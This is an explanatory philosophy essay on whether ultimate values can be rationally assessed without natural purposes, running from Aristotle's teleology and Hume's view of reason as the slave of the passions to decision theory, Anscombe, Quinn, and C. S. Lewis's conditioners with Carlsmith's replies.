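# Can Values Be Rational If Human Nature Has No Purpose?

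## What is a natural purpose, and why did modern thinkers reject the idea?

A natural purpose, or telos, is an end that a thing has because of what it is, not because someone assigned it. Aristotle thought plants, animals and human beings all have one. The idea lost favour in physics in the seventeenth century and in biology after Darwin. This matters for ethics because philosophers still disagree about whether reason can judge people's ultimate aims or only how well they pursue them.

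An heir spends fifty years on food, wine and card games. He harms nobody, enjoys nearly all of it and dies content. Anna thinks his life went wrong. She argues that human beings have capacities for understanding, friendship and useful work, and that a person who never uses them has failed at being human, much as an oak that never puts out leaves has failed at being an oak. Ben thinks nothing went wrong, because the heir wanted pleasure and got it. Ben would criticise the heir's means if he had drunk himself to death at thirty, since that would have been a stupid way to pursue pleasure, but he sees no standard by which pleasure itself could be the wrong thing to want. Pleasure was the heir's ultimate end, something he valued for its own sake. Like David Hume, Ben holds that ultimate ends are extra-rational, meaning that reason can neither justify nor criticise them.

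Aristotelian critics answer that Ben has adopted materialism, a picture of nature in which nothing has a purpose, rather than discovered a limit of reason. They think this picture rules out Anna's comparison with the oak from the start. Part of their answer is historical and concerns what philosophers once believed and why they stopped believing it.

### The four causes

Aristotle used "cause" more widely than modern English does, for anything that answers a "why" question about a thing. In *Physics*, he distinguished four kinds, and a bronze statue has all of them. The material cause is the bronze the statue is made of. The formal cause is the shape that makes it a statue rather than a lump. The efficient cause is the source of the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* points out that for Aristotle this is, more exactly, the art of bronze-casting that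 the sculptor applies, rather than the sculptor. The final cause is what the whole process is for, here the finished statue. Someone who watched the sculptor make the mould, melt the metal and pour it, without knowing that the aim was a statue, could describe every step and still not understand why the steps came in that order.

A statue gets its purpose from its sculptor, and a fork from the people who make it and eat with it. Nobody disputes that such assigned purposes exist. Aristotle made the controversial claim that an acorn also has a purpose, without a maker or user to give it one. He observed that natural things contain their own source of movement and growth, while a bed or a coat does not. The sophist Antiphon had argued that a thing's real nature is its material, because if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not a bed. Aristotle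 replied that although beds do not come from beds, human beings do come from human beings, so a living thing's nature includes its form as well as its material. An acorn comes from an oak and grows towards the form of an oak unless something stops it.

Only the best stage of a thing's development counts as its end in this sense, so Aristotle mocked a poet who called a man's death the end for which he was born. Natural things can also fail to reach their ends. Aristotle regarded monstrous births as mistakes in nature, like a doctor's pouring out the wrong dose. So if we know what an acorn grows towards, we have a standard for judging whether an oak is doing well or badly. Anna wants a standard of this kind for the heir. Aristotle tried to supply one with his function argument, which starts from what is distinctive of human beings.

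Aristotle's account does not require a mind inside the acorn or behind it. Spiders and swallows build without deliberating. People who have mastered a craft do not deliberate either, and Aristotle wrote that if the art of ship-building were in the wood, the wood would turn into ships by nature. Readers have often complained that he treats nature as if it were a person with plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that he modelled nature on the ordered steps of a craft, not on the craftsman's beliefs and desires.

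Aristotle also defended natural ends against a strong objection. Rain falls because vapour cools, not in order to make the corn grow, and the same might be true of teeth. Perhaps sharp teeth come up in front and broad ones behind by necessity, and animals that happen to have a useful arrangement survive while the others perish, as the earlier philosopher Empedocles had suggested. Aristotle replied that teeth come up this way always or nearly always, which is too regular for coincidence. If such things must be either coincidence or for an end, they are for an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads this as an inference to the best explanation rather than a proof. That seems right, and it means that the argument is only as strong as the claim that no third explanation exists.

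### Medieval doubts

According to Pasnau (2020), in *Teleology in the Later Middle Ages*, nearly every medieval philosopher agreed that nature acts for a purpose, but few kept Aristotle's account of how. Problems with the idea therefore predate the new physics, which is popularly credited with removing purposes from European thought. Medieval philosophers had come to treat the efficient cause, the thing that pushes or produces, as the model for all causes. On that model, a final cause looks very odd. If an acorn grows for the sake of the full-grown oak, its final cause does not exist yet and perhaps never will, so it is hard to see how it can bring anything about now.

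Medieval writers most often cited the reply of the Persian philosopher Avicenna, that the end already exists as a thought in a mind and can act as a cause in that form. Averroës, writing in Muslim Spain in the twelfth century, objected with the example of a man who wants to visit the bath-house. The thought of the bath moves him, so it is an efficient cause, but his end is the real bath. Although Pasnau considers the dispute mainly verbal, it shows how closely both sides tied ends to minds, which acorns don't have. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas concluded that things without reason reach their ends as an arrow reaches its target, because someone else has aimed them. God aims them by giving each thing its nature. The acorn still has its end by nature, but only because God gave it that nature, which makes natural purposes harder to distinguish from assigned ones.

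William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century Franciscan friar, went furthest in questioning purposes in nature. He thought the nature of fire was enough to explain why it heats wood and does not cool it. In his view, somebody "strictly following reason" would say that the question of purpose applies only to voluntary actions. He believed on faith that God has a plan for everything, but denied that reason could establish it. Pasnau stresses that such scepticism was unusual. In practice, though, less sceptical philosophers also wrote little about final causes in nature. They thought that guessing at God's plan was no part of natural philosophy, and they discussed ends mostly in ethics. Bacon and Descartes were therefore asking for a smaller change than one might suppose when they later told students of nature to stop looking for purposes.

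### The critics of the seventeenth century

Francis Bacon objected to final causes on grounds of method. In *The advancement of learning* (1605), he called the search for them "misplaced". A person who learns that eyelashes are there to protect the sight has learned something true, but may then be satisfied and never ask what physical process makes hair grow there. Bacon therefore moved ends out of physics and into metaphysics, and he insisted that the two kinds of answer are compatible. He was harsher in *The New Organon* (1620), where he traced final causes to human nature rather than the nature of the universe and held that they corrupt the sciences, "except such as have to do with human action". Ethics has to do with human action, so even Bacon's harsher view leaves Anna room to talk about ends.

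René Descartes appealed to modesty instead. In *Selections from the Principles of Philosophy*, Descartes (1644) argued that people should not presume to share in God's counsels, and so they should study God as the efficient cause of things and not look for his purposes. This argument concerns only what human beings can know, so the world may still be full of purposes.

Baruch Spinoza, the Dutch philosopher who identified God with nature, denied that nature has any purposes. In *Ethics* (1677), he considered a house built to be lived in, which seems the clearest case of a final cause. He argued that this means only that somebody pictured the comforts of living indoors and wanted a house. The desire came first and produced the building, so it is really an efficient cause. People think of it as something more because they know what they want but not what makes them want it. They then assume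 that nature also acts for purposes. They find teeth good for chewing and the sun good for seeing by, know that they did not make these things, and conclude that some ruler of the world made them for human use.

Spinoza used the same reasoning against the idea that nature makes mistakes. "Perfect" first meant "finished as the maker intended". People later formed general ideas of what a horse or a tree should look like, and called natural things imperfect when they fell short, as though nature had failed to make what it intended. On Spinoza's account, a calf born with two heads is no failure, since it follows from its causes as necessarily as any other calf. Good and bad are likewise ways of thinking that come from comparing things. Music is good for a melancholy man, bad for a mourner, and neither for the deaf. Spinoza still used "good" for whatever people certainly know will bring them nearer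 to a model of human nature that they have set before themselves. He could therefore agree with Anna that the heir fell short of a model, but not that nature had set it.

Bacon, Descartes and Spinoza were writing mainly about nature as a whole. Thomas Hobbes, a thoroughgoing materialist, applied the denial of purpose directly to human life. In "Of the Difference of Manners", a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he rejected the "utmost aim" and "greatest good" of the old moral philosophers. He held that happiness is "a continual progress of the desire, from one object to another", and that a person whose desires had ended could no more live than one whose senses had stopped. By this measure, the heir lived rather well. Hobbes could fault him for neglecting to secure the means to his later pleasures, but not for failing to fulfil a human purpose, because Hobbes denied that there was one.

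### Darwin's third explanation

Living things remained hard to explain without purposes. As late as 1790, Immanuel Kant thought that no Newton would ever explain a blade of grass without them. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) supplied the third explanation that Aristotle's argument about teeth had left out. Animals vary, and offspring inherit many of the variations. Animals whose teeth suit their food leave more offspring, and over many generations the useful arrangement becomes the usual one. The match between teeth and food is then neither a coincidence nor the result of a purpose. According to Aristotle, Empedocles had already proposed that the fit survive and the unfit die, but he lacked an explanation of how the survivors' arrangement becomes regular, which inheritance provides.

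Darwin removed the best reason for believing in natural ends, though he did not show that they are impossible. This was a serious loss because the theory had rested on being the best explanation available. He also cast doubt on the idea that species have fixed natures, to which those ends were supposed to belong.

### Materialism and the denial of purposes

Materialism here means the view that nature consists of physical things and processes, with no purposes among its basic features. In *Which naturalism?*, Cottingham (2022) describes the dominant modern form as the doctrine that nothing exists apart from the material world described by physics. He adds that few of its defenders think every truth can be translated into statements about matter.

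A materialist in this sense must deny that purposes are basic to nature, but someone can deny this without being a materialist. Descartes excluded final causes from physics, yet he held that God is not a body and that the soul is immaterial. Ockham, a friar, saw no rational ground for attributing ends to fire or falling stones. The charge that people gave up natural purposes because they had become materialists therefore fits Hobbes well, but not most of the others.

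Descartes poses another problem for the Aristotelian critics. He rejected ends in physics, yet, as Cottingham points out, he believed that a "natural light" of reason gives human beings access to what is objectively good and true. The critics can fairly reply that for Descartes this light came from God, and that someone like Ben, who believes in neither God nor natural ends, has nothing comparable to rely on. But then the problem is the loss of both beliefs together, rather than the loss of natural ends alone.

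Materialism is a view about what exists, while four other positions concern the status of morality. We can distinguish these four by changing the heir's story. Suppose he had promised to support his sick brother but stopped paying to buy better wine. He feels no guilt, and everyone in his town thinks he acted properly.

- Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. A realist can hold that the heir did wrong even though he and the whole town disagree.
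- Nihilism is the view that nothing is morally right or wrong. A nihilist denies that the heir did wrong, and would equally deny that paying was the right thing to do. As a theory of moral language, philosophers call this error theory, because it implies that people who call the heir's conduct wrong are making a mistake.
- Relativism is the view that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or framework. By the town's code the heir did nothing wrong, by a stricter code he did, and no further fact decides between the codes.
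- Subjectivism is the view that what is good for or required of a person depends on that person's own attitudes. Here the town's opinion is beside the point. If the heir still cares about his brother, or about keeping his word, he ought to have paid, and if he cares about neither, he had no such obligation.

A telos is not part of the definition of realism. Anna's realism relies on one, but someone could agree with her that the heir wronged his brother and also agree with Ben that human beings have no telos.

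## What does it mean to place ethics outside reason?

When Ben calls ultimate ends extra-rational, he means that they lie outside reason, not that they are irrational. Neither a love of card games nor a devotion to nursing the sick breaks a rule of reasoning. Ben can still find the heir dull, feel sorry for the brother and vote to tax the wine. He denies only that better information or clearer thinking would have corrected the heir's ends. The classic argument for this view is in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40).

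### Hume on reason and desire

Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reason and passion never conflict, although people often describe temptation as a fight between the two and praise the person in whom reason wins. By "passion" he meant any desire, aversion or emotion, including mild ones.

Hume began by dividing reasoning into two kinds. One kind compares ideas, as in mathematics, and nobody acts on arithmetic alone. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts. The other kind works out causes and effects from experience. A thirsty man can use it to work out that a well has water in it, but he cares about the well only because he is thirsty. If he cared about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that one produces the other would not move him. So reasoning directs an impulse that comes from somewhere else, usually the prospect of pleasure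 or pain.

Hume then argued that reason cannot hold a passion back either. He thought only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse, and he had just argued that reasoning produces no impulses. On this view, when a drinker puts the bottle down, another desire has stopped him, such as the desire to live longer. Hume concluded that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume's claim that reason alone cannot motivate action seems to conflict with experience, because people resist temptation by thinking coolly. Hume replied that some passions are calm. Benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children cause so little disturbance that people know them mainly by their effects. Reasoning is also calm, so people confuse the two. On his account, what people call strength of mind is the victory of calm passions over violent ones. This explains how someone could mistake a desire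 for reason, but it does not prove that every cool motive is a desire. Someone who thinks that the belief "I ought to visit my brother" can motivate a visit by itself will attribute the same experience to the belief rather than to a calm passion.

Hume's second argument, which does not depend on what moves people, is that passions cannot be true or false because they represent nothing. A belief can be true or false because it represents something and can fail to match it. When he was angry, he claimed, his anger no more referred to another object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall did. That is hard to accept, since people are usually angry with somebody about something, but the argument does not need it. A farmer who believes that it will rain is wrong if the day stays dry, while a farmer who wants rain is only disappointed. A desire can be about rain without being a claim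 that it will rain, or any other claim that could be false.

Hume allowed two loose senses in which a passion can be unreasonable. It may rest on a false belief, like the fear of a burglar who is not there, or it may lead someone to choose means that will not work. In both cases the mistake is in the judgement, and the passion ends when the judgement changes. Someone who longs for a fruit stops longing for it once he learns that it tastes foul. Where there is no such mistake, Hume held that no preference is contrary to reason, even a preference for "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He said the same of a man who would accept total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, so his argument applies to saintly and monstrous preferences alike. Many readers find this impossible to believe, and the British philosopher Derek Parfit later argued that some preferences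 are irrational even when they involve no mistake of fact.

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume extended the argument to morality. He argued that moral convictions lead people to act and stop them from acting, which reasoning alone cannot do, so moral convictions do not come from reasoning alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls this the Influence Argument. Hume also considered whether wrongdoing is a kind of factual error. A man might see a nasty fruit from a distance, mistake it for a delicious one and take the wrong route to it. Hume thought these were the only two kinds of error the man could make, yet nobody would call him wicked for either. If error were the essence of vice, a mistake about an apple would be as vicious as the same mistake about a kingdom.

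Hume gives the example of an oak that drops an acorn, which grows into a sapling that eventually grows taller than the parent tree and kills it. The sapling stands in the same relation to its parent as a murderer who has killed his father, but nobody blames a sapling. Hume was arguing against philosophers who thought that right and wrong consist in eternal relations between things, which people could discover as they discover geometry. The example is a weaker objection to Anna's view, because she judges oaks by a standard for oaks and people by a standard for people, so she doesn't have to find the sapling guilty. The passage on "is" and "ought" at the end of the same chapter is a more direct challenge to her view.

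None of this made Hume a nihilist. He held that actions can be "laudable or blameable", though they cannot be reasonable or unreasonable.

### Expected utility

Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, makes a similar division between what people believe and what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes it as a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside the question of which desires are appropriate. Its central rule tells a person to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula, in which the sum runs over all the possible outcomes:

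EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is an act and o is a possible outcome. P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome if the person does A, and U(o) is its utility, a number that measures how much the person prefers it.

Suppose two actors, Clara and Daniel, are each offered work in a distant city. They agree that moving gives an 80% chance of fame and otherwise nothing, while staying guarantees a close friendship that would not survive the move. Each gives "nothing" a utility of 0.

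| | Utility of fame | Utility of friendship | Expected utility of moving | Expected utility of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 10 | 6 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 6 | Move |
| Daniel | 5 | 6 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 6 | Stay |

Neither has made a mistake. Clara would stay if she learned that her chance of fame was below 60%, because the expected utility of moving would then fall below 6. Daniel would stay whatever the odds, because even if fame were certain, he would be giving up 6 to get 5.

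The numbers are derived from preferences between gambles, using a method that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944. Clara's friendship gets a 6 because she would be equally happy with the friendship for certain or with a 60% chance of fame. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so nobody can conclude from Clara's 10 and Daniel's 5 that she wants fame twice as much as he does. The numbers show only whether each person prefers fame or friendship, and by how much relative to having neither.

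Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's choices among gambles fit the formula exactly when her preferences meet four conditions. She must be able to compare any two options. However bad an outcome is, she must be willing to accept some small chance of it in exchange for some gain. If two gambles share an outcome with the same probability, that outcome must make no difference to her choice between them. And her preferences must not run in a circle. Suppose a drinker prefers port to claret, sherry to port, and claret to sherry. He starts with claret, swaps it for port, swaps the port for sherry, and then pays a dollar to swap the sherry for claret. He now has the wine he started with and a dollar less, although each swap gave him a wine he preferred to the one he gave up.

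Philosophers dispute some of these conditions, especially the one about shared outcomes, which many sensible people violate when they can avoid all risk. The conditions are still stricter than anything in Hume, who thought a person could knowingly prefer his own lesser good to his greater without being irrational. But they restrict only how preferences fit together. Clara may want fame, the relief of poverty or the largest collection of bottle tops in Europe. She may even prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger, if her other preferences are consistent with that.

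Decision theory is not evidence for Hume's view, because leaving ends aside does not show that reason cannot judge them. The economist and philosopher John Broome uses the same formula but takes utility to measure what is objectively better. Anna could do the same, giving high utilities to outcomes in which people use their human capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will start one. His intention to press the button fits his other attitudes perfectly. On a desire-based theory of reasons, which is Ben's, he therefore ought to press it. On a value-based theory he is just as coherent, but he ought not to press it, because nuclear war is not worth bringing about. Decision theory alone does not settle which theory of reasons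 is right.

David Lewis, an American philosopher, argued that people whose desires were necessarily tied to their beliefs about what is good would become incoherent as they learned new things. Some critics have replied that his proof doesn't apply to every version of this tie, and others that the proof rests on a false assumption.

Demanding consistency while placing no limit on what people may want also creates a problem. The drinker can protest that having claret instead of sherry is different from having claret instead of port, so his preferences are not circular. If every such difference counts, nobody's preferences are ever inconsistent, and the theory rules nothing out. One remedy is to rule that some differences are not worth caring about, but that is a judgement about what it is reasonable to want. Ben would do better to reply that whether the drinker really cares about the difference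 is a psychological fact. This reply deals with most people who make such excuses, but it would still excuse a drinker who sincerely cared about the difference, however silly it was.

### Are values like priors?

Hume's view is common among the rationalists, an online community devoted to better reasoning that grew up around the website LessWrong. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith presents the community's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, as the model of a "deep atheist". Carlsmith defines deep atheism as a fundamental mistrust towards nature and "bare intelligence". A deep atheist rejects not only God but also the hope that nature or intelligence tends towards the good. In Yudkowsky's view, intelligence helps people achieve their goals but does not settle which goals to pursue, so a very intelligent machine might aim only to make paperclips. Carlsmith shares Yudkowsky's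 doubts about moral realism and is sympathetic to much of the rest of his view.

Another rationalist, Scott Alexander, compares some values to priors, the degrees of belief people hold before seeing the evidence, in Slate Star Codex's *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018). He describes values as rules of thumb that have hardened into ends. Evolution supplied some of them as instincts, and children pick up others so early that they work as "practically-innate hyperpriors". He thinks all values are unjustifiable at some level and that people need some anyway. The comparison is attractive because it makes Ben's position look ordinary. Scientists also have to start from beliefs that no earlier evidence supports, and few people conclude that science is irrational.

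But evidence can bring people with different priors together. Suppose two doctors disagree about whether a drug works. One puts the odds at 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) and the other at 4 to 1 (80%). They then see five independent trial results, each four times likelier if the drug works than if it doesn't. Under conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning from evidence, each doctor multiplies the odds by four for every result, or by 1,024 in total. The sceptic ends at 256 to 1 (99.6%) and the enthusiast at 4,096 to 1 (99.98%), so the gap between them shrinks from sixty percentage points to less than half a point. Their starting points hardly matter, provided they agree on how strongly each result counts and neither started out certain.

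Clara and Daniel, by contrast, can interview every actor who ever moved to the city and agree on every fact about fame and friendship, and she may still give fame a 10 while he gives it a 5. Daniel might meet someone famous during the interviews and begin to envy her. The meeting would then have caused a new desire, but it would not have been evidence against his old one. On Hume's account, Daniel's 5 is not an estimate of anything, so it can't be a poor estimate in the way the sceptical doctor's 20% is if the drug works.

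Ben can accept all this, since he never thought values were beliefs. But he can't defend values by comparing them to priors, which are reasonable largely because evidence can correct them. A moral realist may answer that values do aim at something, and that people can get better at seeing it. Carlsmith points out that realists who think reason gives access to the good should then expect intelligent aliens to agree with us about morality, as they would about mathematics. Nobody can check this prediction yet.

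### What reason can still do

Hume's view leaves much room for moral argument. Carlsmith allows that, besides finding means and correcting false beliefs about the world, intelligence can help people follow an argument's logic, understand their own psychology and invent cases that test their concepts. The heir may think he enjoys cards when a week's diary would show that they bore him. He may have stopped paying his brother because he wrongly believed his brother had recovered. Or he may care more about his brother than about wine but spend the money on wine out of habit, in which case Ben can tell him he is acting against his strongest desire.

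Reasoning can also expose conflicts among a person's values. Alexander illustrates this with a dialogue between Simplicio, who wants criminals to suffer even when their suffering deters nobody, and Sophisticus, who regards this wish as a leftover from an old rule of thumb for keeping communities safe. Simplicio replies that Sophisticus's love of Yellowstone National Park is likewise a leftover from a rule of thumb for finding food, yet Sophisticus still doesn't want to pave the park over. Sophisticus then makes a better argument, that wanting people to suffer conflicts with other values they share, such as wanting people to be happy. Simplicio answers that punishment is still good even then, though other goods may outweigh it, and that preserving Yellowstone also means giving up jobs and cheaper housing. Sophisticus objects that only punishment aims at making people worse off. When Simplicio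 asks which principle makes that difference important, Sophisticus has no answer ready.

Each of them has had to admit something he would rather have left out. But every argument in the exchange appeals to a value that at least one of them already holds. When two values conflict, pointing out the conflict does not settle which should take priority. Ben faces the same limit with an heir who knows all the facts, chooses his wines well and wants nothing that conflicts with his pleasures. Ben might still change him by taking him to a concert or to his brother's bedside. On Hume's view, though, Ben would be giving the heir a new desire, not showing him that his old desires were wrong.

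## Does denying humans a natural purpose make values unintelligible?

Ben can say how well the heir pursues pleasure, but if Anna asks what makes pleasure worth building a life on, he can only answer that the heir wants it. The Aristotelian critics think that anyone who takes purposes out of nature will end up with this answer. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An ultimate value makes sense as a reason for acting only if something makes it worth having.
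2. For ultimate values, only the natural end of the person who holds them could do that.
3. Materialism denies that anything has a natural end.
4. So if materialism is true, ultimate values are brute facts about people's minds, which reason cannot assess.

We can explain why a means is worth having without appealing to a natural purpose. A coat, for example, is worth having because it keeps out the cold. An ultimate end isn't wanted for the sake of anything else, so its worth must come from somewhere else, and the critics look for it in the person's nature. Anna's comparison with the oak implies that understanding and friendship are good for the heir because of what he is, whether or not he wants them.

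The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, although a materialist who finds no purposes among the basic features of nature might still find some among less basic ones, for instance in biology. The same conclusion would follow for non-materialists who reject natural ends.

The word "brute" is less clear, because critics who use it often conflate three complaints about values without a telos: that nobody can explain them, justify them, or make sense of them.

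### Unexplained, unjustified or unintelligible?

Suppose a widow spends ten years trying to bankrupt the man who swindled her husband, and she wants his ruin for its own sake. Her friends can explain her pursuit by her grief and temper. They also find it intelligible, because they can see what attracts her about his ruin. They may still think it unjustified.

Materialists can explain values by their causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes two theories that appeal to the brain's reward system, which releases the chemical dopamine. Carolyn Morillo identifies desires with episodes of pleasure, and those episodes with the release of dopamine. Timothy Schroeder thinks the system produces a kind of unconscious learning, with pleasure as a side effect, and he identifies desires with the learning. Upbringing must also be part of the explanation, since nobody is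 born wanting a particular hockey team to win. Both theories may be wrong, but on a materialist view the heir's love of claret has causes that can explain it, just as his accent does.

The critics may object that causes of this sort are the wrong kind of explanation. In *Final Cause, or, Hammers and Letters in a Lifeless Universe* (2010), the science-fiction writer John C. Wright gives a popular version of the contrast between mechanical causes, which explain an event by what bumped into what before it, and final causes, which explain it by the outcome somebody feared or desired. But materialists agree that people act with purposes in mind. They think, as Spinoza did about the man who wanted a house, that the desire is one of the causes of the action.

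So the complaint that values are unexplained fails. But explaining how the widow came to hate the swindler does not settle whether she should stop, and a blow to the head could also give someone a new value. The other two complaints need separate arguments, and the best of those arguments support premise 1.

### A saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe considered a man who wants a saucer of mud. People will ask him what he wants it for. If he says that mud soothes his bad knee, or that this mud comes from the river where he grew up, they will understand him, even if they would never want it themselves. If he insists that he wants it for nothing and sees nothing good about it, they will wonder what he means by "want".

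According to *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009), Anscombe set two conditions for making sense of such a wish. The man must see the mud "under the aspect of some good", and what he has in mind must really be "one of the many forms of good". The mud need not have the good feature. If it does nothing for his knee, he is mistaken about mud, but his wish still makes sense because relief from pain really is good.

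The example makes it hard to believe that anything could be an ultimate end without some account of what is attractive about it, but it doesn't show that the attractive feature must have something to do with the man's telos. It also doesn't count against the heir. He drinks claret because he enjoys it, and enjoyment is about the clearest answer anyone could give to Anscombe's question. Anna understands what he saw in wine, but thinks he should have wanted other things. Her complaint is that his life was unjustified, and showing that some other wish would be unintelligible doesn't support it.

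Some philosophers think Anscombe's conditions are too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that rats want to get away from cats although they seem to have no idea of goodness, so people's desires may not need one either. Defenders can reply that the wanted thing only has to appear good, much as a face looks familiar, which takes no belief about goodness. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, objects that things still appear good after people get them, while the desire for them usually ends. An employee who wants to ask for a raise stops wanting to once she has asked, though asking may still seem good to her. This is a fair objection to defining desire as an appearance of goodness, but Premise 1 can survive it because the premise concerns when a desire makes sense as a reason, not what a desire is.

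### The man who turns on radios

The American philosopher Warren Quinn asked more directly whether a desire provides a reason. He imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he saw turned off, but not in order to hear music, news or anything else. In a passage that Pineda-Oliva quotes, Quinn calls this disposition "basic rather than instrumental", so it has the form of an ultimate end. Quinn doubted that this disposition would give him any reason to turn on a radio.

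People who meet the man with the mud can't tell what he is after. They would know what the radio man is after, and could predict what he will do in any room, but they would not see why he should do it. Quinn was attacking the theory that a desire is just a disposition to bring something about. If that theory is right, and if desires supply reasons, as Ben believes, then the radio man has a reason to turn on every radio he passes. If he has no such reason, then a disposition to pursue an end is not enough to make the end worth pursuing, and something else must make it so, as premise 1 requires.

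Pineda-Oliva defends the theory and accepts that the radio man has both a desire and a reason, at least in the sense in which any desire makes sense of the action it causes. He thinks the case seems strange only because the man acts for the sake of the action itself, as people often do, for example when they follow a bird's flight for no further purpose. He then supposes instead that the man is disposed to be in noisy places. Nobody would hesitate to say that the man wants noise if, in a quiet room, he turns on a radio, opens the windows to let in traffic noise, or starts singing.

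This is persuasive about desires but less so about reasons. The noise-lover's actions fit together, so his goal is easy to recognise. But if he gets nothing out of the noise, his friends may still wonder what is good about it. Watching a bird seems reasonable because we assume the watcher enjoys the sight or finds it beautiful. If his eyes followed birds but he felt nothing, he would be in the same position as the radio man.

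Ben has a better reply: ordinary wanting involves much more than a tendency to act. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Nora wants tea. She tends to make some, but she also finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, keeps thinking about it, and sees having it as good. On what the encyclopedia calls holistic theories, having a desire means having enough of these features. Quinn's radio man has only the tendency to act. Suppose we give him the rest, so that his spirits rise when a dial lights up, a silent set makes him a little sad, he learns to repair old radios, and he visits another collector on Sundays. He is now an odd sort of enthusiast, but his love of radios is connected with friendship and skill, and other people can understand it without supposing that he has a natural purpose.

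Philosophers who study well-being have a similar dispute about odd desires. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, argues that even counting blades of grass can make someone's life go better, provided they can describe it in a way that shows others its appeal. *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* offers a simpler condition, that something about the object must appeal to the person. On that view, a good description is only evidence of an attraction, so someone too shy or inarticulate to explain the appeal may benefit as much as someone who explains it well. Ben will prefer this condition because whether something appeals to a person is a psychological fact.

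Quinn's supporters can answer that the enthusiast's delight helps only because delight is good. If there were nothing good about it, adding it to the push would produce two brute facts instead of one. Ben will reply that he can't imagine what more the delight would need. Both sides agree that a bare push is not enough, but they disagree about whether a feeling can supply what is missing on its own or only because it is good. So Ben can accept premise 1 if "worth having" means appealing to the person concerned, while the critics need it to mean more than that.

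### Lewis's conditioners

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the novelist and literary scholar C. S. Lewis made a related case against treating values as products of nature. He used the Chinese word "Tao", or "way", for the traditional morality that he thought all cultures broadly share, including justice, good faith, and duties to parents and children. He noticed that people who dismiss parts of this morality as sentiment usually keep other parts, such as concern for future generations, which they say rest on instinct. Lewis replied that instincts conflict, so telling people to obey instinct doesn't tell them which one to follow. Someone who ranks the instinct to preserve the species above the instinct to save his own life needs a standard for the ranking, and Lewis argued that this standard cannot be one of the competing instincts.

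Lewis then imagined a small group, the "conditioners", with the power to give all later generations whatever conscience it chooses. The conditioners know how to produce a sense of duty and must decide whether to keep doing so. They can't ask what duty requires, because duty is on trial and "cannot also be the judge". They can't appeal to the survival of the species either, since they must also decide whether people should keep caring about that. Lewis thought they would be left only with desires that were never supposed to have any authority, like the urge to scratch an itch, and would act on whichever impulse happened to be strongest. He thought they would have given up the standard by which anyone could call them good or bad, so he did not assume they would be wicked.

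Lewis agreed with the critics that values cannot rest on natural causes alone, but he did not rely on premise 2. He thought the basic principles of the Tao were self-evident, like mathematical axioms, and so did not depend on humans having a natural purpose. When he wrote of a thing's "final cause (if any)", he left open whether it had a purpose. One can therefore share the critics' worry about materialism without accepting their appeal to a natural human purpose.

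Carlsmith discusses Lewis's book in the same series of essays as deep atheism, partly because he thinks advanced AI could give some people now alive a power like the conditioners'. His first objection is that even if something terrible follows from there being no objective morality, that does not show that objective morality exists. If it does not exist, believing in it dogmatically will not make the conditioners' power legitimate.

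Lewis saw part of this problem. He admitted that a true doctrine might destroy any society that accepted it, and that a person who gives up values altogether does not contradict himself. His charge of contradiction applies to people who reject some traditional values in the name of others. The story of the conditioners shows at most that rejecting all of them would have grave consequences.

Carlsmith also doubts that denying humans a natural purpose has consequences as severe as Lewis thought. Lewis offered only two possibilities: people are rational spirits bound by the Tao, or they are raw material for masters who follow their own impulses. Carlsmith replies that someone can think values are wholly natural and still be a vegetarian, an art critic or a lover of trees. People can learn what causes them to love trees and still value trees as more than timber.

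Carlsmith thinks the conditioners could be guided by the values they already have. He imagines people who could make themselves love rocks and cruelty instead of joy and beauty. They can refuse, he says, because the change would cut them off from joy and beauty and create a crueller world, which they don't want. Lewis would object that they are using their present love of joy to justify keeping it. Carlsmith accepts this and sees no confusion in it, as long as they don't think they are consulting an authority outside themselves.

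This is a good answer to the claim that only impulse would be left. A conditioner who cares about joy, fairness and old churches can weigh a passing urge against them and decide to resist it. But a conditioner who loved cruelty could go through the same steps and decide to keep his cruelty. So Carlsmith shows how values without a Tao could guide people intelligibly, but not that reason would favour the kind conditioner over the cruel one. His argument therefore doesn't weaken the complaint from Lewis and the critics that such values are unjustified.

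Carlsmith himself concedes a related difficulty, which is that people who reject objective morality find it hard to say how changing someone's ultimate values by argument differs from conditioning. Lewis contrasted old birds teaching young ones to fly with a poultry-keeper who shapes his birds for his own purposes. A Roman father who teaches his son that it is noble to die for Rome, and believes it, is passing on what he takes to be a truth. If he thinks there is no truth to pass on, he seems only to be making the boy useful. Arguing only from values a person already has does not solve the problem for small children, whose values are not yet settled.

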